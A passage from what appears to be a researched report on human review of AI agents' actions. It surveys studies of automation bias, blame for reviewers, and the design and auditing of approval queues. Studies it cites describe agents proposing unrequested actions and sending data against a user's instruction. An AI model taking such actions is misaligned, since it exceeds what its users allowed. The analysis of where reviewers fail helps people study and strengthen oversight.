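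A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, repeated much of the Pakistani study's design with 72 physicians and the newer ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the physicians also saw ratings of how accurate the model's advice was likely to be, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. This shows that a warning can help, but because both groups received flawed advice, the trial couldn't measure how much harm the errors did.

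Results may differ in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not, and found no detectable difference in their decisions. This suggests that physicians with real patients do not simply copy what a model gives them. However, the chatbot's output contained no planted errors, and copying would have been undetectable where the chatbot agreed with the physicians. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most of the randomised evidence comes from written cases or structured tasks, which leave out much of what happens in a consultation.

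### Errands, office work and an X-ray laboratory

Fewer studies cover other kinds of work. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time and allowed the actions that the tasks required 94.1% of the time.

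Only 21% of participants let the agent post publicly that they were travelling, and 35% let it read their recent bank transactions or permanently delete an old work timesheet, but 88% let it call the airport to confirm a flight. Many people would welcome that call even if they hadn't requested it, so it seems harsh to count it as a mistake. Excluding the call, participants blocked 68% of the unrequested actions. The session took about 11 minutes and didn't involve anyone's real bank account.

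*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied approvals for office tasks. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless in isolation. In one example, a user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copied raw invoices into a file, then asked permission to send that file to the auditor, who was an approved recipient.

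With an ordinary approval request, volunteers stopped 45% of the unsafe actions. With the best of the four displays that Hossain and colleagues tested, which showed the user's original instruction and where the file's contents had come from, volunteers stopped 76%. They also took about twice as long over each decision and approved slightly fewer of the safe requests. Only 20 volunteers used each display, and the analysis was exploratory. Still, a difference this large suggests that people miss many mistakes because their screen shows too little of the information they need to catch them.

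Evidence from real work is rarer. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) tracked errors in three laboratory experiments in which a human worked with a team of AI agents. The human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that the helper agents introduced. These low percentages are less alarming because agents found many errors first, so the human may never have had a chance to notice them. The agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense. The count necessarily leaves out the most important errors, those that nobody noticed.

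In other studies, people check an agent's work after it has finished. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 employees of a large technology company judged whether an agent had completed its tasks correctly, but the group was too small for firm conclusions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises several such studies, including one in which a display designed to help people find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. The programmers who missed hidden defects were similarly overconfident.

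### Why the rates cannot be averaged

Five of these studies give something like a catch rate.

| Study | Who checked | What counted as a catch | How often something was wrong | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | Refusing a dangerous command | Once in a session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Fixing a hidden defect | 1 task in 3, plus visible failures | 39% |
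| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary request | 20 volunteers | Denying a request that broke the user's instructions | 1 request in 2 | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people from outside the software industry | Denying an action that the user had not requested | 7 actions in 18 | 60% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians | Keeping a right answer against wrong advice | About 1 answer in 8 | 65% |

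The simple average is about 44%, but it doesn't represent any actual reviewer's work. Fixing a defect is harder than refusing a command because the reviewer has to find the fault and then repair it. The physicians' 65% covers only decisions in which they had already written down the right answer, which is an unusual advantage. The employee who reviews deletions doesn't have it, because they see the agent's proposal before forming a view.

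The studies also differ in how often mistakes occurred. The lowest detection rate comes from the experiment in which danger was rarest, which fits Wolfe's picture-search results. Most of the other studies contained far more mistakes than any firm would tolerate, so their participants had reason to stay suspicious. If rarity is the main cause of the low rate, reviewers of a reliable agent will catch a smaller share of mistakes than most of these figures suggest. But the testers in that experiment also had less at stake than most reviewers and saw only a command, and no study has varied these conditions separately.

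A catch rate means little without a count of false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every mistake. The participants in the studies of errands and office work approved more than 90% of the legitimate requests, so they were telling good requests from bad ones to some extent.

### What is still missing

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) argues that research on oversight consists mostly of theory or controlled studies of artificial tasks, and has lost touch with how people supervise AI at work. The studies described here largely support that criticism. None followed the same reviewers for months while they did their own jobs, with their own customers and reputations at risk. The steepest recorded decline, from 17% to 5%, happened within single sessions. Nobody knows whether reviewers recover overnight or become less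 careful from week to week.

Long-term studies are hard to do because a missed mistake usually leaves no sign that anyone missed it. Researchers would have to plant mistakes in real work, which could harm customers, or pay experts to recheck a sample of approved actions. Independent researchers should also repeat Anthropic's experiment with other companies' agents and with people working on their own code. Few of the studies compare the reviewer with someone who does the whole job by hand. A clerk who deletes records without an agent makes mistakes too, and a firm deciding whether to use an agent needs to know how many.

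The logistics firm's agents make 960 deletions a day. At one mistake in 1,000, that is about 240 mistakes in a year of 250 working days. If each missed mistake cost $500, the firm would lose about $42,000 a year with a reviewer who caught 65% of them, and $114,000 with one who caught 5%. The firm can't tell from published research which of these figures is closer to its own.

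## Is it fair to blame the person who approved the action?

Anthropic's testers refused only about one in seven dangerous commands, so an employee who approves a wrong deletion has probably done what most people would do in their place. A manager may still blame the employee, because the log shows who approved the deletion and when, and blaming that person is the quickest way to explain a $100,000 loss to a customer.

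### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person nearest to a complex machine can absorb the blame for its failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A crumple zone protects the people in the car, but blaming the person protects the machine at that person's expense. Elish thinks this can happen by accident as well as by design.

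One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system, and a valve jammed open when it should have closed. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident "primarily on human error". Elish accepts that the workers and operators made mistakes. But managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and had kept the reactor running, and the designers had left the operators to infer the water level.

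In 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, leaving two fairly young pilots in control who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled and crashed less than five minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots only had to lower the nose, but the aircraft's warnings misled them. The stall alarm stopped when the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading, and it started again whenever a pilot began to lower the nose. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. French investigators listed several causes, but American news reports focused on the pilots.

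Elish also criticises the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the pilot is officially the only part of the system that malfunctioned. A vendor could do the same with the deletion agent by saying it works correctly if it asks before it deletes. Every wrong deletion that a reviewer approved would then count as the reviewer's error.

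People don't always blame the operator. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led to massive overdoses in six known accidents, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had been working on the case for months by the time the public heard about it. Elish expects operators to get the blame mainly in the first days after a highly publicised accident.

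Her evidence is a few famous accidents and their press coverage, mostly American, so it can't show how often this happens. She also writes about whom the public blames, which may differ from who is legally liable. But the two can affect each other, as when some of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors moved the AI's share of the blame to the user or the victim.

### The safety driver in Arizona

Elish's paper opens with a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The legal consequences were still unclear when Elish wrote.

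The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. At 45 mph, a car travels about 110 metres in that time. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking and relied on the driver to react in an emergency. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard.

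The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and failure to guard against their complacency, along with Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. The board does not assign blame, though most readers probably take "probable cause" to mean fault. Federal law prohibits using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

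Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). Its self-driving unit had no formal safety plan. Uber later told investigators that its improved software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, and prosecutors declined to charge the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and was sentenced to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) quotes the prosecutor as saying she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.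 The authorities said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on another phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone.

Vasquez was only partly a moral crumple zone. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who could not see the water level, she could have seen the road and had a brake pedal. The investigators also ruled out a lack of experience or knowledge of the system. If she was watching television, she deserved blame. However, the NTSB called long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and a company that tests automated cars should plan for it. Uber had instead removed the colleague who might have noticed that she was looking down. Her conviction was less unfair than the lack of criminal charges against anyone who made that decision.

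### How a Florida jury divided the fault

Civil courts can divide fault between a person and a company more easily than criminal courts can. In 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She was killed, and he was seriously injured.

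McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who also sued Tesla. The company said McGee alone was at fault. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and Tesla had told drivers to stay attentive. The plaintiffs answered that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake if something was in its way.

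In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%, and set the compensation at $129 million. Tesla owed about $43 million of this, because Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

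The jurors thought McGee's carelessness made him about twice as much at fault as Tesla, but they still held the company responsible. The punitive damages were for Tesla's own conduct, so McGee's share of the fault did not reduce them. A different jury might have set different percentages. McGee was a customer who chose to use Autopilot, whereas Vasquez and the logistics firm's employee were doing jobs their employers had designed. This seems a good reason to assign an employee a smaller share.

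### Rules that require a human

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, believes that many laws invite this kind of blame. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), he examined 41 policies and made an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Many policies let governments use algorithms for important decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
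2. People mostly cannot do what these policies ask. They follow bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often do so in the wrong cases.
3. The condition therefore gives little protection, but it makes a flawed algorithm seem safe enough to use.
4. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was overseeing it.

Green wants an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. Green also wants the public to be able to review this evidence before the agency starts using the algorithm.

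His second step may be too pessimistic, since reviewers' detection rates vary widely and improve when people see the right information. The third has some experimental support. In the 2024 study *Putting a human in the loop*, 66% of participants preferred an algorithm to an equally accurate human when they had to hand over a decision completely. That share rose by seven percentage points when they could adjust the recommendation. They also felt more confident in the results, even though their adjustments made the final decisions less accurate. However, the participants were individuals choosing help with a task, and a government agency might be harder to reassure.

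Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar problem with commercial AI agents. Guidelines and on-screen messages urge users to review claims and double-check for mistakes, but vendors provide almost none of the tools needed to do so.

Green's argument is weaker against a rule that also requires the organisation to equip the overseer, as Article 26 of the EU AI Act does. But if regulators accept an organisation chart as proof of compliance, a firm can satisfy them while its reviewers approve code they cannot read.

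### Someone to ask

The best reply to Green is that having a named person accountable is still better than having nobody. People who expect to explain a decision have a reason to make it carefully, and an injured customer has someone to ask. SmarterArticles reports that MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group, after consulting a panel of AI experts in September 2026, advised organisations to "Name a human accountable for every decision." They also recommended governing the whole system, including the developers and the company that deploys it, which SmarterArticles points out is much harder than naming someone.

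Having someone to ask is of limited use if that person doesn't know the answer. The interview study of 16 American workers found this problem among bankers who had to explain software's loan decisions to customers. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) calls this position "explainer-of-record". One loan officer remembered two customers in very similar situations. The software had approved one and refused the other, and he could only say, "Uh, I don't know man, I'm sorry." Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt because of medical costs or a natural disaster. The managers thought the software had failed to account for what mattered in these cases, but they had little means of correcting it.

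Other workers in the study, who had management jobs, could go against the AI's recommendation but had to justify doing so. A recruiting director said that once the recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." A reviewer in this position has to give reasons for refusing an action but not for approving it.

Lee and colleagues call the general problem "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers remain accountable for results after authority over those results has passed to the AI. They spoke only to workers, not to the managers who chose the systems. Still, the bankers are a good counterexample to the idea that it is enough to name any human as accountable. The person who answers to the customer should know, or be able to find out, why the decision was made, and should be able to change it. At the logistics firm, that person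 is more likely to be the manager in charge of the deletion agent than the employee who approves its requests.

### Does having to answer make people more careful?

Experiments give mixed support to the claim that accountability deters carelessness. In "Accountability and automation bias" (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick again used their flight simulator with its fallible aid, but told some students that they would have to justify their performance. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not accountable. Students accountable for something else, such as how quickly they responded, did not improve in the same way. This makes sense, because the quickest response is to do whatever the aid recommends. A firm that holds its reviewers accountable for clearing the queue on time could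 make their checking worse.

Accountability had less effect on professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in a simulator study that making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

Researchers have run few later tests. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, except when they were held accountable. This agrees with the result from 2000, but even the better aid was wrong far more often than most firms would accept from an agent.

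Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had a less encouraging result in *Check the box!*, an experiment on hiring. They asked 93 people, most of them psychology students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using ratings from an AI dashboard. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. One group read that they were responsible for the decision, had a legal obligation to verify the ratings and would have to answer questions about their reasoning. They felt more responsible than the control group but did not check more. Another group read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check, and they did check more. People who checked more also tended to choose better applicants.

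The two warnings differed in several ways, so it is hard to tell which words mattered. Telling people only that they are responsible may worry them without giving them a reason to doubt the ratings. If so, the logistics firm would gain more from showing its employees some of the agent's past mistakes than from reminding them that they are responsible.

It may also matter when people learn that they are accountable. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) cites a review which found that accountability usually works best when people hear about it before they decide and don't know whom they will have to satisfy. If an employee learns only after the deletion that they were the "accountable human", that knowledge could not have made them more careful. In Wilkins's experiment, 40 people played a computer game with an automated partner. Those who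 expected an interview afterwards played differently from those who did not, but Wilkins did not test whether they could catch the partner's mistakes. Wilkins also points out that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last.

Incentives, like accountability, can give people a reason to check. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that better incentives reduced people's over-reliance on AI advice, and attributes some of that over-reliance to the incentives rather than to the people themselves. None of these results shows that harsher blame produces better checking, because the experiments asked people to explain themselves, which is much milder than threatening to dismiss them, and none followed employees who review an AI agent's actions for a living.

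### When is blame fair?

Blaming a reviewer is fair only if they could reasonably have done better. Knowledge and control are the usual tests, and the cases above help to show what a reviewer needs in practice:

- **Knowledge.** The reviewer could see, or easily find out, what was wrong with the action, and knew that the agent sometimes made such mistakes. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked the one reading they needed.
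- **Time.** The reviewer had long enough to make a proper check, including at busy times of the day.
- **Skill.** The reviewer could recognise the mistake and knew what to do about it. The Air France pilots had presumably learned how to recover from a stall, but had little practice in flying without the automation.
- **Authority to refuse.** A refusal would actually have stopped the action. The bankers could disagree with a refused loan but could not approve it.
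- **No penalty for refusing.** The reviewer did not risk a missed target, a bad appraisal or an argument with the team each time they said no.

The last condition cannot be absolute. A nurse should refuse to give a dose that would obviously kill a patient, even if the doctor will be furious. The more serious and obvious the harm, the more trouble we can fairly expect someone to accept to prevent it. But a clerk should not have to risk their job every time they have doubts about a deletion.

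A reviewer can also be at fault for lacking one of these things. Someone who skipped the training cannot use ignorance as an excuse. A reviewer who has everything on the list may still not deserve blame, because careful people miss things too. The employee was unlucky rather than careless if they looked up the customer's orders, found nothing because the billing system was out of date, and approved the deletion.

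### The employee in two versions of the case

The facts of the deleted-records case could differ like this:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The screen names the customer, marks the account "active" and warns that the deletion is permanent | The screen shows a line of database code |
| Time | 20 requests a day, with four minutes for each | 960 requests a day, with thirty seconds for each |
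| Skill | The employee has managed customer records for years and has seen the agent's past mistakes | The employee cannot read code and has only ever approved requests |
| Authority | A refusal stops the deletion | A supervisor can reverse a refusal and usually does |
| Penalty | None | Each refusal counts against a daily target |

Suppose that in both versions the employee clicked "approve" after two seconds without reading anything.

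In version A, it is fair to blame the employee, who had what they needed and did not use it. Automation bias makes the lapse easier to understand, especially if the agent had been right for months, and the firm should take this into account. But it does not fully excuse the employee, just as drivers who look at their phones are still to blame even though many others do it. The size of the loss, however, is a poor guide to how much blame the employee deserves. The same careless click on an ordinary record would have cost $500, and the firm might never have noticed. Dismissing someone over the $100,000 deletion while ignoring the $500 ones would punish them largely for bad luck.

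The employee's fault also doesn't reduce anyone else's. Blame has no fixed total, unlike the $100,000 that a court divides into shares. The firm should still have kept a backup, and the vendor should have built an undo function.

In version B, it would be unfair to blame the employee for the loss. They were careless, but even a careful person who spent the full thirty seconds on the request could not have recognised the mistake. This excuse differs from the one Thompson rejects, that any colleague would have clicked the same button.

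The employee in version B did know that they could not read what they were approving, and it is fair to expect them to tell somebody. If they told their manager, who replied that the queue had to be empty by the end of the day, the manager deserves most of the blame. If they said nothing for a year because the work was easy, they deserve some blame for their silence, though less if colleagues who complained had lost their jobs.

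Many real cases will fall between the two. For example, the screen might clearly say "active", but the employee has only thirty seconds for each request. That is enough time to read one word, so missing it once in a quiet hour might be careless, but missing it on the nine-hundredth request of the day is mostly the fault of whoever set the workload. The firm has records of how many requests the employee handled, what the screen showed and what happened to people who refused, and it should have to produce them before it disciplines the employee.

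## What makes human checks work better, and when should software replace them?

An employee who has thirty seconds to check each deletion cannot do it properly, and blaming them for mistakes does not give the next employee more time. The firm can change which requests reach a person, what that person sees, and how it finds out whether the checks work. It can also hand some of the checking to software, as Anthropic did by default for most individual users of Claude Code in August 2026.

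### When to ask

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares two safeguards for the same agent: one sends a person five actions a day for approval, and the other sends 500. Someone who gets five requests can read each one carefully, but someone who gets 500 is probably clicking "approve" out of habit by the three-hundredth harmless request, so the second safeguard is probably less safe than it looks. Every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so asking about a harmless action has a downside even if the reviewer answers correctly.

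Turan built a simulation to find the best escalation rate, meaning the share of an agent's actions that go to a person. Software called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen score go ahead, and the rest go to a simulated reviewer, who catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a limit, *C*. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, down to a minimum of 20%. After *n* reviews, the chance is

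*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. If *C* is 25, the simulated reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Reviews before the reviewer tires (*C*) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at the best rate | Dangerous actions that get through if everything goes to the reviewer |
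|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the human reviewer was worse than using the best escalation rate in all three cases. Below that rate, the guard lets too many dangerous actions through without review, and above it, harmless requests tire the reviewer before the dangerous ones arrive.

No people took part, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers from fatigue, even overnight. Turan chose hard cases, labeling 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or a block, so the best rates of 64% to 72% don't show what to expect at a firm whose agent is wrong once in 1,000 times. The labels are also debatable. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the pragmatic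 one rated 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one only 45.

The result also depends on how well the guard separates dangerous actions from harmless ones. If its scores were random, it would be best to send the reviewer every action, because the exhausted reviewer still catches a fifth of the dangerous ones. Sending fewer actions helps only if the ones removed from the queue are mostly harmless.

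Reviewers have limited time as well as limited attention, which strengthens the case for asking them to review fewer actions. Suppose a reviewer who spends thirty seconds on each of the logistics firm's 960 daily deletions catches 5% of the mistakes, while one who spends four minutes on each catches 65% of the mistakes in the deletions they check. The slower reviewer can check only 120 deletions a day. Even if the firm picked those 120 at random, the slower reviewer would catch about 8% of all the mistakes, compared with 5% for the faster one. If software could pick 120 that included 60% of the mistakes, the slower reviewer would catch 39% of the total. Most mistakes would still get through, so the firm would need a backup either way.

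Dayos, an automation company, sorts its IT requests by type instead of scoring each action. According to IMDA, it considered how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, questions about progress | Resolve the request with the employee who made it, without an engineer |
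| 30% | Changes to the list of accounts used in bookkeeping, failed connections between systems | Find the cause and propose a repair, which a qualified engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, new software releases, changes to permissions | Nothing |

Every two weeks, a reviewer audits a cross-section of the requests in the top row, including the agent's record of how it classified them. Dayos says it will reconsider the bottom row as safeguards improve. It has not published error rates for any of the three groups, so the example doesn't show how safe this division of work is.

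Sorting actions by type is easy to explain, and ordinary software can enforce it, but one type can include very different cases. Dayos lets the agent handle access requests because someone can withdraw access later. But if an employee gets access to salary files by mistake, they will still know what they read after it is withdrawn. IMDA's wider advice would catch some of these cases, because it suggests asking a person about irreversible actions and also unusual ones, such as an agent picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. IMDA also recommends that systems refuse an action by default when no reviewer is available.

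The logistics firm could start by making most of its deletions reversible. If "delete" moved a record to an archive for three years, most deletions would need no approval. Perhaps 20 a day would still need it, such as the permanent removal of a large customer's file. Reviewing them at four minutes each would take 80 minutes a day.

### What to show the reviewer

Claude Code's users reject its plans far more often than its individual requests, which suggests that people examine plans more closely. IMDA suggests letting reviewers edit a plan as well as accept or reject it. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't started the task. But a flawed plan can look sound, as the plan to delete inactive customers did, and an agent may depart from its plan. Nobody has measured how much harm the rejected plans would have done.

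Mitchell and colleagues also recommend reviewing related actions together. The agent finishes a unit of work and then presents all its changes as a batch. An employee who sees 40 proposed deletions side by side might notice that a dozen of the customers order every two years, which no single request would reveal. Batch review suits changes that have not yet taken effect or that someone can still undo.

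When the reviewer does have to judge a single action, the screen should show the action's consequences. Hossain and colleagues tested four displays, each of which gave volunteers more help than the one before.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
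| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The statement of the consequence might read, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and include who would receive it. The volunteer had to decide whether that broke the user's instruction. Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. The further gain from arranging them is uncertain. It was about eight percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the data are compatible with anything from a gain of 20 points to a loss of four. When the problem depended on a chain of steps, volunteers did no better with the statement than with the log.

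The statements in this experiment were always correct. In a real product, software would have to produce them, and in a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' software detected 107 of 120 violations. A reviewer who learned to trust its statements might miss the other 13, which would again be automation bias. The display therefore links each statement to the recorded events behind it, but the team has not yet tested whether reviewers notice when a statement is wrong.

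A coding agent from Tencent, the Chinese technology company, does something similar for programmers by translating complicated commands into plain language. It explains, for example, that a backup will not change the original database. A good request to delete the two-year customer would have read, "This permanently deletes a customer who has ordered every second spring since 2018." But somebody would first have had to realise that the order history mattered and connect it to the screen.

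Explanations of the agent's reasons have had mixed results. Hossain and colleagues cite studies in which explanations made people rely on AI too much, and others in which they helped by making the AI's answer easier to check. For example, the explanation "No open orders" is useful if it links to the orders so that the reviewer can check them.

### Getting people to think before they approve

Reviewers tend to agree with an answer they have already seen, so Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people record their own decision before they see the agent's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found some experimental support for this in "To Trust or to Think" (2021), where they tested designs that made people decide first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask to see it. People followed fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.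 They also liked the more effective designs less, which gives vendors a reason not to offer them.

Independent human judgements can also be combined statistically with an AI's. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) describes this as a well-documented way to do better than either alone. Researchers understand much less about when it helps to have people work directly with an AI's output.

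It is hard to get an independent judgement from someone who approves an agent's actions. If the queue contains only proposed deletions, the employee knows what the agent has proposed before opening each request. The firm could mix in accounts that the agent proposed to keep and ask the employee whether to delete or keep each one. But that would add work and might take as long as doing the job without the agent, so it makes sense only for a few important records.

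An option that takes less effort is to ask reviewers a question when they approve an action, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" An employee who had to write "no invoice for a year means the customer has left" might have realised that this was false. IMDA similarly suggests requiring a written reason before someone approves or rejects a high-risk action. Approvals and refusals should both need a reason, because reviewers who must justify only their refusals will probably refuse less often. Even then, a busy employee may paste the same sentence into every request. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest offering a choice of actions. A reviewer who has to choose between deleting, archiving and keeping a record must at least compare them.

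### Looking after the reviewer

Better screens do little for someone who is exhausted or no longer knows the work. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend enforced breaks, shifts, and rotating people between tasks or between doing the same task with and without AI. The old experiments on keeping watch support breaks, though nobody knows how quickly an agent's reviewers recover. However, someone who has just rotated in doesn't know what the agent did that morning.

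Regular practice without AI would plausibly help people keep the skills they need to recognise a mistake, but neither the Polish nor the Norwegian colonoscopy study tested this. At the logistics firm, an employee might handle 20 old accounts by hand each month. This would take little time and could also reveal customers whose habits the agent's rules don't cover.

Training people to evaluate AI critically is also on the list, but training alone is not enough. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of it and still did worse when the advice contained errors. Training probably works better if people see their results. The programmers who reviewed an agent's code fixed more hidden defects after seeing their first results, although by then they also expected the code to contain some.

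The remaining proposals concern the reviewer's job. Reviewers should have the expertise to judge the work, should not benefit from approving it, and should not have targets that reward speed. These changes cost the vendor nothing but may be very expensive for the deployer, which could be why firms prefer to add a warning to the screen.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that any one remedy is enough and recommend combining several. This is reasonable, but much of their support comes from other kinds of automation, some of the remedies are their own new ideas, and they report no trial of the full combination.

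### How to tell whether the checking works

IMDA advises firms to audit their reviewers by tracking how long they take to respond and their override rate, the share of proposed actions that they reject or change. A low override rate may mean that reviewers approve without looking, or that the agent's proposals are good.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. Between their earliest and latest reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Averaging across reviewers gives a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.5% to 36.6%. The approval rate alone cannot show whether the reviewers became careless, the agents improved, or the programmers learned which tasks to give them.

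The override rate can mislead even when the agent stays the same. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 deletions, of which 30 are wrong, and two employees review all of them.

| | First employee | Second employee |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong deletions rejected | 30 | 4 |
| Correct deletions rejected | 0 | 26 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Share of wrong deletions caught | 100% | 13% |

The first employee makes no errors. The second lets 26 mistakes through, which cost the firm $500 each, or $13,000 in total. A manager who looked only at the override rate would think the two were equally good.

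If the agent improved until only three deletions in 1,000 were wrong, a perfect reviewer's override rate would fall to 0.3%, and the manager might accuse the reviewer of not looking. Setting a target override rate would make this worse, because an employee who needs to reach 3% can do so by rejecting harmless deletions.

Response times have similar problems, since an expert may need only five seconds and a distracted employee may leave a request open during lunch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking at whether people take longer over complicated requests, and whether they look for more information when more is at stake. These signs are better but still indirect. Most of the programmers who missed hidden defects had made some extra check, but often of the wrong thing.

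Planted errors provide a more direct test. The firm adds to the queue some deletions that it knows are wrong, and the software ensures that approving them deletes nothing. If the firm planted ten errors, the first employee would catch them all and the second would probably catch one or two. The firm should also check some of each employee's rejections, because someone who rejects everything would pass the test.

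Having an expert recheck a sample of real approvals doesn't work well when mistakes are rare. If one approved deletion in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 200 has about an 82% chance of containing no mistakes. The sample would give the firm some idea of how reliable the agent is, but almost no information about the reviewer. Ten planted errors are enough to tell an excellent reviewer from a very poor one, but not someone who catches 60% of mistakes from someone who catches 50%.

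Planted errors also take up reviewers' time. If the firm plants many, mistakes stop being rare, so reviewers may be more attentive than they would be otherwise. That could be an advantage, and airports already show their baggage screeners images of fake weapons partly to keep them alert. But employees may also conclude that the agent is worse than it is and start rejecting good deletions. And the firm can plant only mistakes it has thought of, so before it lost the two-year customer, it might not have thought to include such a case.

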